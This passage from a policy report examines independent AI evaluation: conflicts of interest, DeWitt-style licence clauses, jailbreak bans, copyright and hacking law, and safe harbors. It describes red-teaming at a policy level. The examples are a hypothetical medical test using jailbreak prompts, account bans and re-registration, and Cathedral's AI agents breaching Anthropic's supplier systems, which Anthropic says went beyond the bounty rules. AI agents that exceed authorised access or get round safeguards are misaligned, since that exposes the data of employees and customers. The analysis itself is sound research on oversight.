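Singh and colleagues also found that the leaderboard showed users closed commercial models more often than models with public weights, and removed fewer of the closed models. Developers of closed models therefore collected more data on what Arena users like and could tune their models to those preferences. New votes would not fix this problem. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to a typical user, which is a narrower skill than being useful over a long piece of work.

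Once a model is public, an uninvited tester can get around this kind of selection, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4. The tester can measure the version people use without seeing the discarded ones.

### Cooperation depends on the developer

Nobody can test a closed model before release without the developer's permission. The US AI Safety Institute carried out a joint pre-release test with its British counterpart. CAISI inherited the work in June 2025 and has since become CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers and evaluators, so a developer that dislikes the terms can decline them.

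The government can also keep results from the public. In a June 2026 letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced models. An executive order that month had set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Budd asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing where possible.

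CAISI published reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, after that letter, so publication did not stop entirely. If the restriction applied mainly to American models, the public would get uninvited criticism of foreign developers but little about American ones, whose cooperation made the comparisons possible.

Even an evaluator that has an agreement with a developer relies on the developer's employees being willing to talk to it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to Chan, the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and did not specify what the three had done.

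Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI itself had brought in after the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

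The two accounts could both be true. An employee whose job is to brief an outside evaluator can still pass on something he shouldn't, and a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more readily against people who embarrass it. An outsider can't tell which happened here without seeing the messages. The dispute may matter for evaluators either way. The researchers feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company, and an employee who is unsure what he may share will probably tell METR less, even if METR's formal access stays the same.

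### How AI evaluators differ from credit raters

The credit studies did not cover AI evaluators, so any comparison with credit raters is an inference. The biggest difference is that a tester can run a released model again. Nobody could check Hannover Re's Baa1 rating that way, and researchers needed hundreds of borrowers and years of defaults to detect harsh grading. If CAISI marked GLM-5.2 down out of spite, another laboratory could download the same weights and find out within weeks, at least on the public benchmarks, which makes spiteful grading riskier for an AI evaluator than for a credit rater.

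The motive also differs, because CAISI and UK AISI are public bodies with no grade to sell to DeepSeek. Haas's complaint about Moody's would make little sense against them. The remaining suspicion is of national rivalry, or of commercial rivalry in Semgrep's case, and rules against linking grades to payment would not address either.

Missing information probably also affects AI tests differently from credit ratings. A credit analyst who hasn't seen the accounts tends to grade cautiously, which hurts the issuer. An AI tester who lacks the developer's know-how may not get a model to perform as well as it can. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A lower score hurts the developer on a test of usefulness, but on a test of whether a model can attack a company's network, it makes the model look safer than it is. Uninvited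 tests of dangerous abilities are therefore better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't.

For models that are still private, the nearest parallel is the mortgage market, where a rater that published a harsh, unpaid rating risked losing an arranger's future deals. An evaluator that wants early access to the next model has a similar reason to go easy on the current one, even if it takes no money. Researchers could look for this by comparing what evaluators with and without early access publish about the same model after its release. If those with access regularly reported fewer problems, despite having seen more, that would suggest they were protecting their access.

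## Contracts and laws that restrict uninvited AI testing (1983–2026)

The First Amendment protected Moody's opinion of Jefferson County's bonds, and Moody's had made no promise to the school district about what it would publish. Testers of a closed AI model, by contrast, usually have to accept the developer's terms before using it. Software companies have used licence terms to control uninvited tests since the 1980s, beginning with databases.

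### The DeWitt clause

Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill (1983) timed several database systems on standard tasks in *Benchmarking Database Systems A Systematic Approach*, and Oracle's did badly. According to the timings in Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired*, Oracle's system took over 100 times as long as the fastest systems to combine two tables without an index, a lookup structure that lets a database find records without reading every one. A rival machine called the IDM did equally badly on that task but was among the fastest once the tables had indexes. With indexes, Oracle's system still took at least four times as long as the commercial version of Ingres, another competitor.

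David DeWitt, an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin at the time, recalled in Dyck's *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (2002) that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, then telephoned DeWitt's department head and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university kept him. But according to DeWitt and Levine's *Not just correct, but correct and fast*, every database vendor except IBM then changed its licence to forbid customers from publishing test results without permission, a term now called a DeWitt clause.

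Vendors argue that the clause protects the public from tests of outdated versions and misleading tests by competitors. The concern is reasonable, since even a neutral tester can run a product badly. IBM's licence addressed it without a veto by letting customers publish results if they disclosed their full method, installed the latest updates and followed IBM's tuning advice.

Because outsiders could not publish test results, the results had to come from vendors. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray published a comparison of database systems and got vendors to supply figures by promising not to name their products. The fastest, listed as "Lean and Mean", handled 400 transactions a second, and the slowest, listed as "Funny", handled one. An industry council later set rules for publishing results and made audits compulsory in 1993.

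DeWitt and Levine credit this competition with dramatic improvements in speed, so testing by consent was useful. But customers could almost never reproduce the vendors' results, and rumours persisted of special versions tuned for the tests. Gray called a salesperson's figure "a guarantee that the product will never exceed the quoted performance". AI developers later made their products look better in a similar way, by publishing only their best scores on Chatbot Arena.

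The DeWitt clause spread from databases to other software. Salesforce's terms, as Luu quotes them, barred customers from using the service even to monitor its performance. Some companies have since resisted such bans. *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) points out that by 2020 Amazon's cloud terms made customers agree that Amazon could test their products and publish the results, regardless of the customers' own terms. Databricks announced in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) that it was dropping its own ban. Many cloud vendors keep theirs, according to Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking*.

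### Would a court enforce it?

The best-known ruling concerns Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software. The company put a notice on its disks and download page forbidding customers to publish reviews or test results without its consent, and tried to use it to suppress an online magazine's comparison of six firewalls. New York's attorney general sued, and in January 2003 a state judge, Marilyn Shafer, permanently barred the company from using the notice.

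Accounts differ on how far the ruling went. CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* reports that the judge found the ban unenforceable. Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce Docket Sheet* (2003) attributes this to the notice being separate from the licence. But FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) stresses that the judge did not declare such bans unenforceable in themselves. The judge objected to the notice as deceptive because it presented the ban as one of several "rules and regulations" that did not exist. A vendor that put the same ban plainly in its licence could therefore argue that the ruling did not apply.

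The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 gave individuals firmer protection by voiding terms in standard contracts that bar them from publishing reviews or performance assessments, or penalise them for doing so. The act probably does not cover contracts between businesses, according to ZwillGen's *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms*. A doctor who tests a chatbot on a personal subscription is therefore in a better position to publish the results than a hospital with a business account.

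A clause can deter people even if no court would enforce it. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, argues that companies benefit from such terms because most people assume they are bound by whatever they agreed to. The database clauses fit this argument, since several researchers had thought about challenging them but none had done so by the time of the Network Associates ruling, 20 years after DeWitt's benchmark.

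### A medical test, clause by clause

AI researchers have complained mainly about terms that restrict the testing itself. Suppose a doctor wants to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. They pay for an account and write 600 questions in the words of ordinary patients, plus 400 designed to get past the model's safeguards. Several kinds of rules could hinder this test.

**Prohibited outputs.** Developers publish lists of uses they forbid. One study of jailbreaks used forbidden scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy, including "Health Consultation", legal advice and financial advice. Testing whether a model gives dangerous advice requires asking for answers that such a policy is meant to prevent.

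The 400 persuasive questions are jailbreak attempts. In 2024, OpenAI's terms of use forbade users from bypassing its safety measures. The Chinese company Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts on its chatbot, Ernie, so the researchers involved left Ernie out of their main experiment.

A rate limit slows the doctor's test but does not prevent it. A model's answers vary, so the doctor asks each question 20 times, which makes 20,000 requests. If the developer allows 50 a minute, the test takes just under seven hours.

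OpenAI's terms also forbade customers to use its output to develop competing models. Counting dangerous answers does not do that, but if the doctor's employer sells a medical chatbot, training it on those answers could breach the contract.

A developer can respond to a published result even without a DeWitt clause, a contract term that bars publishing test results without permission. After a researcher reported that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted material, the company banned him twice and changed its terms to threaten "legal action or a permanent ban" for attempts to infringe copyright. He opened two more accounts to finish the study, but Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

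A ban partway through a test can also distort the result. Suppose the test has 600 ordinary questions and 400 persuasive ones, and the model would give dangerous answers to 1 per cent of the ordinary questions and 20 per cent of the persuasive ones. The complete test would find 86 dangerous answers, or 8.6 per cent. If the developer closes the account after 100 of the persuasive questions, the doctor has 26 dangerous answers to 700 questions, or 3.7 per cent, and the model appears less than half as dangerous. Reporting the two groups separately avoids this error, but the estimate for persuasive questions is less precise than the complete test would give.

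### Two kinds of safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of seven developers and found that none fully protected independent researchers. They proposed that developers voluntarily offer a legal and a technical safe harbor. The first is a promise not to sue over good-faith research in the public interest if the researcher follows established practice for disclosing security flaws, and the second is a promise not to close the researcher's account.

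The doctor would need both promises, because a promise not to sue would not have saved the last 300 questions, and a promise to keep the account open would not prevent a later lawsuit.

Both promises depend on who decides whether research is in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision to their "sole discretion" in the policies Longpre and colleagues examined. Longpre and colleagues considered changing who decides the most important condition of a legal safe harbor, because a developer embarrassed by a result is badly placed to judge the person who produced it.

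A larger group, again led by Longpre, developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). It proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, developer disclosure programmes that would protect people who report flaws, and a shared body to pass reports on to everyone affected. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so if the doctor found one and told only a single developer, patients who used other chatbots would still be exposed.

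Coordinated disclosure usually gives the developer time to fix a flaw before the public hears of it. This delay is sensible when disclosure would reveal a prompt that anyone could copy. It is harder to justify for a simple failure rate, because patients could use that information immediately and it would not help attackers.

### Is a jailbreak illegal?

Breaking a contract is not normally a crime, but researchers also worried about a copyright law. Section 1201 of the US copyright code, which Congress added in 1998, generally forbids circumventing (getting past) a technical lock that protects a copyrighted work, according to the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office.

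In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers and security groups asked for an exemption to test whether AI systems were trustworthy, for example by looking for bias or harmful output. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, advised against it, and the Librarian followed that advice. The reasoning, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), helped the researchers more than the refusal suggests, because Perlmutter concluded that most of what they described did not break section 1201 in the first place:

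| What the tester does | The Register's view under section 1201 |
|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban | Not circumvention, because the login details are valid |
| Slows down requests to stay within a rate limit | Closer to compliance than to circumvention |
| Uses jailbreak prompts | Does not seem to be circumvention |
| Retrains a model in a way that weakens its refusals | Unlikely to count, since harmless retraining can do the same by accident |
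| Hacks the login system | Could be unlawful, under this and other laws |

The argument about jailbreaks depends on the definition of an access control. A password system keeps out everyone who lacks the password, but an AI filter has no equivalent, because a nearly endless variety of prompts will get through it. The system also handles a jailbreak prompt like any other. The prompt may defeat the safeguard's purpose, but it doesn't disable an access control.

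Perlmutter also thought that an exemption would not solve the researchers' main problem, the developers' control of their own platforms. Even if the government declared a test lawful, the developer could still close the tester's account. The researchers had suggested limiting the exemption to tests authorised by the system's owner or operator, but those tests would not have needed an exemption.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed with the refusal and supported an exemption like the existing one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, said the refusal was not a judgement on the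 policy behind the research.

The weakest part of the decision is its treatment of the fear of liability. The researchers said this fear discouraged people from testing, and Perlmutter gave weight to their lack of concrete examples. But someone who gives up on a test out of caution leaves little evidence, much like the companies that would not complain publicly about rating agencies. Still, an exemption exists to remove a legal barrier, and Perlmutter doubted that section 1201 was one. Clearer advice might have reassured the researchers as well as an exemption would.

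A court could still disagree with the Register, who relied partly on the view of "most district courts". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the reasoning but warns that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security is probably still illegal. It adds that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, remains a risk.

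That act forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not broken it by searching a licence-plate database in exchange for money, because he was entitled to use the database, even for a bad reason. The ruling should help the doctor, who has a valid account and asks questions through the normal interface. But the Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. A tester who returns under a new account after a ban is in a weaker position, because the developer has expressly withdrawn its permission. Such a tester may be safe under section 1201 but still risk liability under the hacking law.

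The next round of exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets deadlines of 7 December 2026 for evidence in favour of new exemptions and 22 February 2027 for opposition. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Those that the Register intends to renew include the exemption for good-faith security research, but it does not clearly cover a test of medical advice, which looks for bad answers rather than security flaws. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) lists captioning, smart televisions, video games and repair among the ten proposed classes, but no class for AI testing.

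### Why developers want control

A developer's strongest reason for restricting tests is that misuse can look the same as research. Someone who wants working malware can claim to be checking whether the model will write it. If a developer stopped suspending accounts whose owners said they were researchers, attackers would claim to be researchers too.

This is an argument for checking who the researchers are, which a developer could do without approving each test. For example, universities could vouch for their staff and take responsibility if staff misused the access. That would exclude capable people without an institution, so a developer would also need a way for them to apply.

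Publishing the results can also spread harm if a paper includes instructions that work. Researchers in the Copyright Office's record reduced this danger by shortening or removing harmful answers and printing only a few examples.

Privacy and security are better reasons for restricting tests that enter a company's internal systems than for restricting the doctor's questions, which expose nobody's records. Entering those systems can expose the company's employees and customers, who have not agreed to take part.

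### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 shows that two parties can disagree about consent even when one has invited the other to test. Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team, sells AI security tools to companies and the government. It reported that its AI agents had reached Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through software from outside suppliers, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

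Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that invites outsiders to look for security flaws and rewards them for reporting what they find. The agents reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages about advanced models. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Washington Post, gives both sides:

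| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the test showed | Weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced companies | Cathedral reached limited parts of the sales, personnel and IT systems, after failing for days to break into Anthropic's own software |
| How serious it was | A wake-up call for American companies | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, and did not reach model weights or customers' conversations with the AI |
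| Whether Cathedral kept to the rules | It followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum | It did not fully follow the programme's rules or truthfully disclose everything it had done |

Anthropic added that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, to review Cathedral's report. He thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

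Stamos's view supports Cathedral on the value of the finding, but it does not settle whether Cathedral went further than the invitation allowed. Both companies also had something to gain from their version, because Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic had been embarrassed by one.

Anthropic can invite people to attack its own systems, but its permission does not automatically extend to software that belongs to its suppliers. A bounty programme therefore needs to state whether it covers suppliers' software and what testers must do if they reach private data.

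Anthropic wrote the rules of its programme and then accused Cathedral of breaking them. Longpre and colleagues objected to "sole discretion" because of situations like this. An independent referee could probably have determined whether Cathedral broke the rules. Computer logs record which files the agents opened and when, so the facts should be much easier to establish than a rating agency's reasons for choosing one grade over another.

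### Access by law

A government can avoid much of this argument by requiring developers to give its evaluators access. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

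An evaluator with this authority does not have to worry, as one who relies on voluntary access does, that the developer will close the account or withhold the next model. A regulator can also pay its evaluators from public funds, whereas the SEC's rule on structured finance gave raters data but no money.

The Commission may use this power only to check whether a developer is complying with the act, if the documents it has obtained are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. It could examine whether a model helps people make weapons. It is less clear that it could order the doctor's test, because bad medical advice may harm many individuals without being a systemic risk in the law's sense. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so the public may learn less than the evaluators do.

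The United States has no equivalent law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals that would each set up government evaluations and allow officials to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest on access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators working there every day could see internal uses of a model that no outside account reveals. They might also come to depend on the goodwill of company staff, so the law would need to protect both their access and their right to publish.
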